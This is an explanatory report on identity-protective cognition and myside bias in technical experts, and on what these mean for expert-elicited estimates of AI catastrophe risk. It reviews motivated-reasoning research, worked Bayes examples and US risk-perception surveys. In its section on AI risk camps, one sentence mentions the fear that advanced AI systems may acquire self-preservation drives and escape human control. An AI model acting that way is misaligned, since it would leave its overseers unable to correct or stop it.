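# Identity-Protective Cognition and Myside Bias Among Technical Experts, and What They Mean for AI Risk Estimates

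## What identity-protective cognition and myside bias are

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence, generate arguments and test hypotheses in favour of one's prior opinion, whether or not a group shares it. Psychologists have studied both mainly in students and members of the public, on subjects such as gun control, climate change and abortion. They know less about specialists, which matters when decisions depend on specialist judgement.

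AI risk assessment is one such place. AI risk models need probabilities that no dataset supplies, so their builders ask experts, who belong to camps whose estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Anyone using these estimates has to ask how much of the gap comes from evidence and reasoning, and how much from belonging to a camp.

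In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) treat the risk of a scenario, such as a criminal group using a language model in a cyberattack, as the product of three quantities: how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. Incident records would be the natural source for these numbers, but few tie harm directly to AI. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) measure what a system can do, but experts still have to judge how much that ability would help a real attacker.

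Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements from experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan stresses that the judgements should be carefully reasoned, that they often take the form of probability distributions, and that elicitation is not a low-cost substitute for doing the science. In Murray and colleagues' version, each expert first answers alone, the experts then discuss their answers, each may revise, and the modellers combine the revised figures. In one sample question, experts are asked to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can solve, and to estimate how likely it is that a crime group with full access to that model could develop a certain type of malware.

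Most probabilities in a risk model are conditional, meaning each is the probability of one step in the scenario given that the earlier steps have happened. An expert who doubts that intruders would ever get into a network must set that doubt aside when estimating whether they could install their code once inside.

Murray and colleagues admit that expert opinion can reflect personal biases, and they try to limit this by combining several experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a similar approach, along with training in probability and anonymous rounds of estimation, but its passage on elicitation covers only cognitive biases. Its example is an expert who overrates a kind of failure because a recent, vivid case comes easily to mind. Averaging removes such errors to the extent that they differ between experts. It does not remove a bias that most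 of the panel shares, which is what we would expect if members of a camp were protecting the camp's position.

### Pet theories and colleagues' beliefs

Motivated reasoning is a wider class that covers any reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes it as an unconscious tendency to fit one's assessment of facts to a goal other than finding out the truth, such as keeping a good opinion of oneself or excusing something one has done. In *Key Insight*, Kahan retells a classic study from the 1950s in which psychologists showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of a football game between their schools and asked about the referees' disputed calls. The best predictor of a student's verdict was whether the call favoured their own school. The researchers concluded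 that the students' attachment to their colleges had shaped what they saw, apparently without their noticing.

Two hypothetical geologists show how myside bias and identity-protective cognition differ. The first has argued for twenty years that a certain fault is inactive. A new survey finds that it slipped in the recent past. She objects that the sample is small and the dating method unreliable, though she accepted the same method when it supported her. Nobody else in her department has a view on the fault, and nobody would think less of her for changing her mind. She shows myside bias because she is defending her own theory.

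The second geologist has never worked on the fault and has no theory about it. But his department built its reputation on declaring the region safe, his mentors signed the report, and a rival department produced the new survey. He too finds the sample small and the dating method shaky. This is identity-protective cognition, because he gives the survey the weight that keeps him in agreement with his colleagues. An editor could not tell the two geologists' referee reports apart. The difference would show only if circumstances changed. If his department welcomed the survey, he would probably come to accept the dating method, while the first geologist would still doubt it.

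Real cases usually mix the two, because people tend to hold the opinions of the groups they belong to. Kahan complains that many researchers confuse them. (He calls bias from prior opinions "confirmation bias", and psychologists often treat myside bias as a form of it.) Someone who protects her group's position will normally hold that position already, so her prior opinion seems to shape how she reads the evidence when group loyalty is shaping both. Myside bias also doesn't require wanting a particular conclusion to be true. A person may dismiss a surprising result because checking it from scratch would be more trouble than an occasional mistake, and Kahan accepts that this can be a sensible policy.

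In *Key Insight*, Kahan argues that groups influence how people interpret facts because members depend on each other for material and emotional support. He lists university faculties among these groups, alongside families, religious denominations and political parties. A member who accepts a claim that discredits the group can lose those ties. If outsiders accept it, the group's reputation falls, and so does the member's own standing. This pressure affects which evidence people look for, how much weight they give it, and whom they regard as knowledgeable. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* defines the phenomenon by a pattern of crediting and dismissing evidence, so a single judgement, such as one harsh review, is not enough to show it.

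Kahan's preferred test is to keep the evidence the same and change what it means for the group. He and his co-authors gave people evidence of global warming after telling some of them about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on carbon emissions unnecessary. People with strong pro-market sympathies, who tend to doubt climate change, rated the evidence as much stronger if they had read about geoengineering. People with anti-market sympathies found it less convincing if they had read about geoengineering than if they had read about the need for tighter emission limits. If people had judged the evidence only by their prior opinions, reading about geoengineering should have made no difference. Nor would the result be explained if reading about geoengineering had hinted at how seriously scientists take warming, because that should have moved both groups in the same direction.

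### Money and ignorance

A financial conflict of interest is a different motive from protecting one's identity, though it can bias a judgement in the same direction. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call a bias motivational when the desirability of an outcome influences the judgement, and they attribute such biases to self-interest, social pressure and organisational context. One of their examples is a bidder who underestimates a project's cost to make the bid more competitive. An AI researcher who owns shares in the company whose system she is assessing is in a similar position. A declaration form would reveal the shares, and the organiser of a panel could then exclude her. Experts do not have to declare on such forms whose good opinion they would lose by giving a high or low risk estimate.

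Montibeller and von Winterfeldt regard every motivational bias as hard to correct. Many cognitive errors, by contrast, can be corrected with a short explanation. For example, an expert who rates two events together as more probable than one of them alone will usually accept the correction. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition of motivational bias mentions social pressure, but none of the five such biases in their catalogue concerns a person's standing in a group. The five cover emotional reactions, the wish to confirm a belief, and the wish for or against particular outcomes and options. An analyst who worked through the catalogue could therefore miss the second geologist's bias.

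In a text that Mooney reprinted in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan explains that researchers turned to group identity because economic interest seemed unable to explain who believes what about climate change or the HPV vaccine. That observation was about the public and may not carry over to AI, where financial and group motives are harder to separate. An employee of an AI company is paid by the company and also works among people who share its outlook. A safety researcher may have a grant that depends on the danger being real, and friends who think it is. One can still separate the motives in principle by asking what would happen if all their colleagues changed their minds while their financial interests stayed the same. A purely financial motive would survive the change.

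In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) compare two explanations for why people dispute scientific findings. The first is that people know too little or reason too poorly, which can produce disagreement without any motive. The second, identity-protective explanation is that people may reason well enough, but conflict between groups disables or redirects their skill. Only the first implies that opposing sides should disagree less among their most skilled members.

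The first account has some support from Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. But the correlation does not show which came first. Researchers who think the danger is fanciful have little reason to learn the vocabulary, and knowing it partly reflects whom they associate with. It is also possible that nobody knows enough. Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which no such experts exist, and the long-run behaviour of systems not yet built could well be a topic of the second kind.

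### The AI risk camps

One group of experts expects advanced AI to remain controllable. Its members tend to see AI as a tool like other software and to think that engineers will deal with problems as they appear. Another group fears that control will fail, because advanced systems may acquire drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and a serious failure might leave no second chance. A third puts present and near harms first, such as misinformation and job losses, and regards attention to extinction as a distraction from them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) describe roughly these three groups in *Why They Disagree*, and Field's survey found clusters of correlated answers that match the first two. Many researchers fit none of the three. "Camp" here means a cluster of experts who share views on AI risk and recognise one another as a side, and the word does not imply that they are biased.

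Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews and found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differ mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Current data don't settle who is right, so group loyalty, honest disagreement, or both could explain the differences. The researchers explicitly decline to say why speakers argue as they do.

### The question to be tested

The group component of an expert's estimate is the part that would change if the same evidence no longer bore on the standing of the expert's group. The geoengineering study suggests how one might measure it. An experimenter could randomly split a set of AI experts into two halves and give both the same report of a safety test, but arrange matters so that the result embarrasses the experts' own camp in only one half. It would be hard to change only the stakes for the group. If the experimenter simply attributed the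 report to a rival camp, for example, experts might rate it lower because they have a reasonable opinion of that camp's past work. No study appears to have run a clean version of this test on experts in AI risk.

The camps could still disagree if the group component were zero, because people can reason in good faith from different assumptions. Even a large group component would not show that a camp is wrong, since people can hold a true belief out of loyalty.

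Without a test of this kind, it is too easy to accuse people of bias. Anyone can say that people who build AI find it convenient to think it safe, or that people who study its dangers find it convenient to think it dangerous. Kahan's warning in the text that Mooney reprinted applies to both claims, because it is circular to infer a motive from a belief's usefulness and then explain the belief by that motive. In *Key Insight*, he also describes what psychologists call naïve realism, the tendency to attribute opponents' beliefs to their values while treating one's own as objective fact. Members of one AI camp who accuse another of tribalism may be right, but they would probably make the accusation even if they were wrong.

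Evidence about the public cannot settle the question, because Kahan's explanation of the public's behaviour rests on a premise that may fail for experts. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change have practically no effect on the climate or on policy. Being wrong does the citizen no harm, while disagreeing with friends may do a good deal, so Kahan calls the group-protective reading of evidence perfectly rational. An expert's estimate, however, may go into a risk model and from there into a decision. Experts also know more and have professional reputations for accuracy to lose. Murray and colleagues once falsified three of the twelve estimates, with their rationales, that they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the episode suggests that knowledge of a field can keep a judgement from being swayed.

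However, forecasts of human extinction can't be scored in time to correct the forecaster, whereas cybersecurity experts often learn when they are wrong. Experts therefore have less incentive to be accurate on the question where the camps differ most. They also depend on their colleagues for jobs, invitations and friendship far more than most citizens depend on fellow partisans. Kahan expects identity-protective reasoning only where a position has become a widely recognised badge of membership. Gun control and climate change have plainly reached that point in American politics, but the evidence for AI risk is thinner. According to Field, online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as terms of abuse, but online quarrels may be a poor guide to how the same people answer a careful question in private.

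## Theory: three explanations of why groups read the same evidence differently

When two groups read the same report and disagree about how much it proves, group loyalty is one possible reason. Another is that some readers lack the knowledge to understand the report or don't think hard enough about it. A third is that the groups started from different beliefs or trust different sources, which can lead even people who reason well to disagree. Researchers have argued over these explanations for decades, largely because all three can lead to the same answers on a questionnaire.

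### Loyalty, ignorance and different starting points

On Kahan's identity-protection account, a biased belief about a public risk can benefit an ordinary citizen by keeping her in good standing with her group. Kahan (2016) adds in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that this harms society, because groups whose members all reason this way are less likely to agree on the best evidence, yet no single member gains by stopping. Kahan also thinks that people who reason well have every incentive to use that skill to defend their group's position. The amplification claim is that this makes them more polarised than people who reason less well.

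Kahan calls such reasoning rational. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, distinguishes epistemic rationality, forming beliefs that respond to the evidence, from instrumental rationality, serving one's own goals. Kahan's citizen is rational only in the second sense, because she serves her goals by neglecting the evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, doubt that protecting one's identity always serves one's goals. Scepticism about covid vaccines became a sign of membership in some conservative American groups, although it could be fatal. If loyalty did keep people from getting vaccinated, the bias can persist even when error does serious personal harm, and an expert's stake in being right is a weaker safeguard than it seems. But many of those who refused may simply have believed what they had heard about the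 vaccine.

The deficit account, which Kahan and colleagues call the science comprehension thesis, attributes disagreement about evidence to people's lack of knowledge and their habit of judging risks by quick intuition. This explains why people make mistakes, but it doesn't obviously explain why Democrats and Republicans make opposite ones. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that readers who cannot interpret a table of results may fall back on their existing beliefs, which often depend on their party. The account predicts that skill should narrow the gap between parties, and some survey evidence fits this prediction. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* reports surprisingly little partisan disagreement on many contentious scientific issues, and a general link between reasoning ability and pro-science beliefs.

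Lack of knowledge and lack of thought are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on party cues, meaning information about which party supports a policy. They found that people relied less on the cue when they had information about the policy itself, but that thinking harder did not reduce this reliance on its own.

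The third explanation requires neither bias nor ignorance. Williams notes that supporters of different parties have different experiences, social circles and information. They also trust different sources, sometimes for good reason. A person who cannot check a climate model may defer to people who share her values because she thinks they are less likely to deceive her. Williams also cites modelling work in which groups come to disagree even though every member wants only the truth. He defends the idea of partisan bias himself, but accepts that these explanations also fit much of the usual evidence for it.

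Research on the pandemic shows how much trust can matter. Pennycook et al. (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, compared three culturally similar countries. In the American sample, better reasoners held fewer misperceptions, but the link was weaker among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats, as one might expect if loyalty were interfering. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* reports that this party difference disappeared after controlling for trust in liberal and conservative media, though a similar difference in risk perception remained. Trust in a news outlet may itself come from loyalty, so the result weakens the case for identity protection without refuting it.

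Groups can also differ in what they accept as a good argument. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that people act by working out what someone like them would do in the situation. They expect standards of justification to vary between disciplines, with some preferring logical argument and others narrative. If so, two experts could weigh the same argument differently because of their training, even if neither is defending a group. The paper does not test this theory.

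| Account | Why the sides disagree | Gap among the most skilled | If only the group meaning of the evidence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | Each side weighs evidence so as to stay in line with its group | Wider, if the amplification claim holds | Weight given to the evidence changes |
| Deficit | People misunderstand the evidence or do not think about it | Narrower | Weight stays the same |
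| Different priors and trust | Each side reasons from its own beliefs and sources | Wider or narrower | Weight stays the same |

One can accept identity protection without the amplification claim, because loyalty might bias everyone to the same degree, regardless of skill.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

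**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose two toxicologists disagree about whether a solvent damages the liver. The sceptic puts the odds that it does at 1:4, a probability of 20%, and the believer puts them at 4:1, or 80%. A new trial finds damage, and both agree that this result is four times as likely if the solvent is harmful as if it is harmless. If they update honestly, the sceptic moves to 4:4, or 50%, and the believer to 16:1, or about 94%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44, though the believer's odds are still sixteen times the sceptic's. Two more independent trials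 with the same result would take them to about 94% and 99.6%. So people who agree on the weight of each piece of evidence can still need several pieces before they agree on the conclusion.

Suppose the sceptic's colleagues have staked their reputation on the solvent. He finds fault with the trial and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. Another sceptic has no such colleagues, but she also sets the ratio at 1 because she knows the laboratory has a record of results nobody could repeat. Two others do the same, one because he had already read the trial and allowed for it in his 20%, and the other because he cannot follow the statistics and ignores them. All four stay at 20%, so we cannot tell the cause of a failure to update from the answers alone.

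Honest updating can even look like polarisation. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study that supports human-caused climate change with a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, raises her probability that humans are responsible from 33% to 60%. Rita, a Republican, raises hers from 1% to 3%. The other two Republicans do not move, because they already knew the study. Nobody has reasoned badly, but the number of Democrats who think humans are probably responsible has risen from two to three, while the number of Republicans who do has stayed at one. A researcher who looked only at those numbers would conclude that the evidence had driven the parties apart.

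Bayes' rule does not specify where the likelihood ratio should come from. Kahan gives the example of a man who is sure that human-caused climate change is not happening. When the man reads a consensus report from the US National Academy of Sciences, he infers that its members have no expertise on the matter. Kahan objects that someone who reasons like this cannot correct a mistake, even when he has valid evidence. This objection is fair when someone dismisses every unwelcome source, but a milder version of the same inference is sound. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that it can be rational to conclude that a source is probably at fault when it may be unreliable and contradicts much of what one knows.

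Suppose both toxicologists think there is an even chance that the laboratory is sound. A sound laboratory had an 80% chance of finding damage if the solvent is harmful and a 20% chance if it is harmless, while an unsound one would have reported damage either way. The likelihood ratio then drops from 4 to 1.5 for both of them, and the sceptic ends up about 27% confident that the solvent is harmful and the believer about 86%. Their trust in the laboratory also changes. The sceptic did not expect a finding of harm, so her confidence that the laboratory is sound falls from 50% to 24%, while the believer's falls only to 40%. They began with equal trust and applied the same rule, but they now disagree about how reliable the laboratory is. An experimenter who asked them only about its reliability would find that their answers matched their opinions of the solvent, although loyalty played no part.

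### Prior beliefs or group identity

In many experiments on motivated reasoning, participants answer that kind of question. In one, by Kahan and two co-authors, members of the public judged whether a highly credentialed scientist was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half read that the scientist thought the risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. Participants were much more likely to consider him an expert when his position was the usual one among people who shared their cultural outlook. Kahan interprets this as people fitting the likelihood ratio to their group's position. The toxicologists' disagreement suggests that honest prior beliefs could produce at least some of this pattern.

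Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the field's two standard designs. In the first, which they call outcome switching, researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a congenial or an uncongenial conclusion. In the second, they attribute identical information to a congenial or an uncongenial source. A randomised experiment isolates the effect of loyalty only if the random assignment changes nothing else that affects the answer. These designs don't meet that condition, because an uncongenial conclusion usually also conflicts with what the reader already believes about the issue.

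One of Kahan's experiments shows how hard it is to tell the three explanations apart. He gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, and described it to them as a measure of open-minded and reflective thinking. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others that sceptics do. People rated the test as more valid when told that their own side did better, and the pattern was strongest among those who had scored highest themselves. Loyalty would explain the ratings, and skill in the service of loyalty would explain why the pattern was strongest among high scorers. But someone with good grounds for accepting climate change also has grounds to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics excel, and people who think harder may be more likely to notice that.

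The same three researchers tested this alternative in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). In three studies of the standard design, they controlled statistically for people's prior factual beliefs about the issue. Political identity still had a robust effect of its own, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication did fairly consistently magnify the effect of prior beliefs. On this reading, sophisticated partisans disagree most because they rely more on what they already believe. Whether that is a fault depends on how well founded those beliefs are. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that numerate people may also be better informed, and a well-informed person is often right to doubt a source that contradicts her.

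*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's judgments with the answer that Bayes' rule requires, instead of asking them to rate evidence. About 500 Americans gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each one they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three, and later they judged the statements again. A person who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should go to 75%. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended closer to the Bayesian answer, although the link was clear on only one of two measures. They also moved further than low scorers on politically welcome signals and less far on unwelcome ones. This put them closer to the correct answer on both, because low scorers had moved too little on welcome signals and too much on unwelcome ones. Without the Bayesian answer for comparison, the difference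 between the groups could have been mistaken for amplified bias.

This is good evidence that skilled people can update properly when they know exactly how reliable the information is, but weaker evidence about how they respond to ordinary arguments. A motivated reader can find nothing to fault in a single word with a stated accuracy, but can question a real study's sample, method or funder. Tappin and colleagues warn that their simplified information differs from the verbal arguments in earlier experiments.

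Kahan had answered part of the critique before Tappin and colleagues published it. He calls loyalty a "third variable" that causes both a partisan's prior belief and the weight she gives to new evidence. If that is usually true, researchers who control for prior beliefs remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Controlling for prior beliefs is informative only when the effect of identity remains afterward. If the effect disappears, the question stays open, because the prior beliefs could have come from loyalty or from honest learning. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre cite a description of this problem as an "empirical catch-22". The effect remained in the 2021 studies and in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which repeated the best-known experiment with a large representative sample. In these studies, something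 connected with identity affected people's answers beyond the prior beliefs the researchers had measured.

Kahan's reply defends the amplification claim less well. He could say that skilled partisans acquired their strong prior beliefs through years of using their reasoning skills to defend their group's views, and none of these experiments rules that out. But then the experiments would no longer support the claim, which would rest on an assumption about how people formed their beliefs.

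### What a valid test must do

Kahan prefers a test in which the evidence stays the same and only its meaning for the group changes. He compares separate groups, rather than the same people before and after, because of a problem with a classic 1979 experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty short summaries of studies on deterrence that used the same methods but reached different results. People on both sides thought more highly of the studies that agreed with them. But the participants had stated their views just beforehand, and some may have felt obliged to stand by them.

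Comparing separate groups solves that problem but not the one about prior beliefs. Kahan cites another experiment in which people watched a film of a demonstration. The researchers told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks saw different things in the same film, disagreeing for example about whether the protesters had blocked passers-by. But viewers may have relied on honest expectations about how each kind of protester behaves to interpret an ambiguous scene. Changing the protesters' cause changed both the group meaning and the relevant prior belief.

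Using a new topic does not fully avoid the problem either. People who read about the risks of nanotechnology divided along political lines, even though most had known nothing about it and so had no opinion of it to defend. But they may well have had opinions about industry and new technology in general, and it can be reasonable to apply those to an unfamiliar case.

The geoengineering experiment comes closest to a valid test. Random assignment balanced prior beliefs about warming across the groups, and the reading material concerned only a remedy, so it changed what the evidence meant for people's commitments without changing how well the evidence fitted their prior beliefs. Its weakness is that the reading material might also have changed something else, such as how much people trusted the source of the evidence.

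What the experimenter measures also matters. In a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues discuss, Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research less favourably than other people did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Had Kunda recorded only the ratings, she would have missed that the evidence had persuaded them. A better measure is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, calculated from the probabilities people give before and after seeing the evidence. Someone who goes from 20% to 33% has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:2, and so has given the evidence a ratio of 2.

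Finally, the participants must have the loyalties that the experimenter wants to study. Kahan criticises a study that drew lessons about climate sceptics from 41 New York University undergraduates, 30 of them women, even though the group with the greatest stake in denying environmental risk is largely conservative white men. By the same standard, an experiment on AI risk would need members of the actual camps rather than a sample of computer science students.

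Two newer designs avoid the problem of prior beliefs in other ways. Thaler asked people for a guess that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, then sent a message claiming that the truth was above or below it. Because people thought either claim equally likely to be true, the message gave them no evidence about whether its sender was reliable. People still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in a direction they liked. Little and Nunnari (2025) describe Thaler's design in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* and base their own on the principle that the order of the evidence should make no difference to a Bayesian. If knowing which party supports a proposal distorts how people read the arguments, the party's endorsement should matter more when it comes before the arguments than when it comes after.

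In the first experiment, which used real American ballot propositions, an endorsement from people's own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but where the endorsement appeared made no difference. The second experiment left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start, apparently because knowing it changed how they read the information.

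Little and Nunnari cautiously suggest that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. AI researchers who defend a position in public debates resemble the participants who had to argue, at least in that respect. If the effect carries over to them, speaking for a camp could affect their reasoning more than belonging to it.

### Motivation without motivated reasoning

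Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different objection to the amplification claim. They accept for the sake of argument that the most numerate people are the most polarised, and ask how this would happen. In the experiment behind the claim, participants had to interpret a table of crime figures from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Finding the right answer takes some arithmetic, and a quick glance suggests the wrong one.

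As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reconstruct Kahan and colleagues' explanation, a person feels threatened and does the arithmetic only when the figures seem at a glance to go against her side. If the figures in fact support her side and she is good with numbers, she gets the right answer, which pleases her. If the figures go against her side but seem at a glance to support it, she has no reason to look further and gives the wrong answer, however numerate she is. Numerical skill therefore helps only when the quick answer is unwelcome, so numerate people on opposing sides disagree more than less numerate people do.

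Nobody in this sequence gives evidence less weight than it deserves out of loyalty; people either calculate correctly or don't calculate. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that there is motivation to reason here but no motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense, which requires people to adjust the weight of evidence to suit their group. As long as this explanation remains possible, even a solid numeracy effect would give no extra support to the identity-protection account.

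Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people do the arithmetic when the numbers describe a skin cream, even though nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they skip it when the same numbers are about guns. Perhaps they are afraid of what they would find, but Glüer-Pagin and Spectre still distinguish that motive for avoiding evidence from bias in weighing it.

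The objection succeeds against Kahan's narrow definition, but Williams counts it as motivated cognition when people apply a lower standard to evidence that confirms their beliefs, and someone who checks only unwelcome results does this. Whether selective checking meets Kahan's definition matters little to anyone who has to use an expert's estimate, because it biases the estimate even if every check is correct. Suppose ten studies favour an expert's camp and ten go against it, and two in each set contain a fatal error. She checks only the unwelcome ones and rightly discards two. If she began with even odds and every study carries a likelihood ratio of 2 for its side, she now holds odds of 4:1 for her camp, when checking all twenty would have left her at even odds. A reviewer who went over the studies she rejected would find nothing wrong with her judgement, because the remaining errors are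 in the two studies she accepted without checking.

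## Public surveys: group values, science literacy and perceived risk

Much of the case for identity-protective cognition rests on opinion surveys, most of them American. In these surveys, people's views on how society should be organised predict which dangers worry them, even when the dangers seem to have little in common. For example, people who fear climate change also tend to fear nuclear power, although it emits almost no carbon.

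### How researchers measure worldviews

A cultural worldview is a position on two scales derived from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The hierarchy scale runs from the belief that authority should follow rank and largely fixed traits, such as sex and class, to the belief that it should not. The individualism scale runs from the belief that people should look after themselves, without help or interference, to the belief that society should secure everyone's welfare and may limit individual choices to do so.

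In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) measured hierarchy and individualism by asking people how strongly they agreed with six statements for each scale. One hierarchy statement is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and one individualism statement is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". They classified people who scored in the top half of both scales as hierarchical individualists, and people in the bottom half of both as egalitarian communitarians.

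People with different combinations of values should fear different things. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, so they resist claims of danger that would justify restricting those activities. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce and industry for inequality and readily believe that they do harm. The other two combinations disagree most about public health and social deviance.

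| Worldview | Expected to see little danger in | Expected to see great danger in |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | Industry and technology | Gun restrictions |
| Egalitarian communitarian | Gun restrictions | Industry and technology |
| Hierarchical communitarian | Compulsory psychiatric treatment | Abortion |
| Egalitarian individualist | Abortion | Compulsory psychiatric treatment |

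The twelve statements measure people's values, and the researchers infer their groups from those values. None of the statements is about who a person's friends are or whose approval matters to them. In the 2012 sample, the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and was only slightly conservative. Worldviews still predicted concern about climate change better than party and ideology did, accounting for 31% of the variation compared with 24%. But few people would call themselves hierarchical individualists, whereas members of the AI risk camps know which camp they belong to.

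### The white male effect

Women worry more than men, and members of minorities more than white people, about dangers such as pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks*, by Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, reports a national survey of 1,275 white and 217 non-white people in which white men differed from everyone else, while non-white men and women gave similar answers. A later paper, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, attributes the difference mainly to about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low.

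Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, point out that the pattern persists after controlling for education, and that men and women perceive risk differently even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment. Their explanation is that some white men dismiss claims of danger that threaten activities their standing depends on.

*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a working paper on the survey, reports telephone interviews with 1,844 Americans between June and September 2004 about environmental dangers, guns and abortion. White men averaged 2.83 on the environmental scale, where higher scores mean more concern, compared with 3.13 for white women and about 3.3 for Black men and women. Nearly half of the white men but only 8% of the Black men were hierarchical individualists. The white men in that group averaged 2.61, while white men who were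 egalitarian communitarians averaged 3.23, not significantly different from Black men with the same outlook. Once the researchers accounted for hierarchical white men as a separate group, neither sex nor race predicted environmental concern. Kahan writes on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that the men who create the effect make up less than a sixth of the population.

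Among white people, a more hierarchical outlook went with a much stronger belief that guns are safe, but among Black people it made little difference. Values alone would not explain this gap. The working paper's explanation is that owning a gun was historically a white privilege in the American South, so guns give status to white people with hierarchical values but not to Black people with the same values.

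Differences in experience could also produce this result. The researchers controlled for living in the countryside and for having grown up there, but not for owning a gun. Someone who has hunted for thirty years without an accident has a reason unrelated to status to think guns are safe.

### Science literacy and climate change

For the 2012 paper, Kahan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults in January 2010 to find out whether people with different worldviews agree more when they know more. Each person rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions tested basic science, for example whether antibiotics kill viruses, and fourteen word problems tested numeracy.

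Concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy and numeracy rose, with correlations of -0.05 and -0.09. It should have risen if people took climate change lightly because they knew too little. Worldview made a far larger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4.

The researchers then combined the two tests into one literacy score and checked whether the gap between worldviews narrowed as the score rose. It widened, and their regression equation shows by how much. Take one person who is a standard deviation above the mean on both worldview scales, and another who is a standard deviation below it on both. The equation implies that the gap between their ratings is

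**gap = 1.52 + 0.14 × literacy score**

with the gap and the literacy score both in standard deviations. At low literacy, one standard deviation below the mean, the gap is 1.38, or about 4.7 points on the ten-point scale. At high literacy, one standard deviation above the mean, it is 1.66, or about 5.6 points. The same calculation for nuclear power gives about 1.5 points at low literacy and 2.6 at high literacy.

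Most of the disagreement about climate change already existed among people who knew little science, and it was about a fifth larger among people who knew more. This widening only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.10, against a threshold of about 3.00), and including it raised the share of variation that the equation accounts for from 30% to 31%. The survey is good evidence that science literacy does not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that it widens the gap.

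About four-fifths of the widening came from hierarchical individualists, who worried less as their scores rose. Egalitarian communitarians hardly changed, perhaps because their ratings were already near the top of the scale. On nuclear power, people of both outlooks worried less the more science they knew, but concern fell about twice as fast among hierarchical individualists. If both sides had been using their knowledge only to defend their group, egalitarian communitarians should have worried more about nuclear power the more they knew. Some of this pattern looks like ordinary learning, with hierarchical individualists drawing a stronger conclusion from what they learned.

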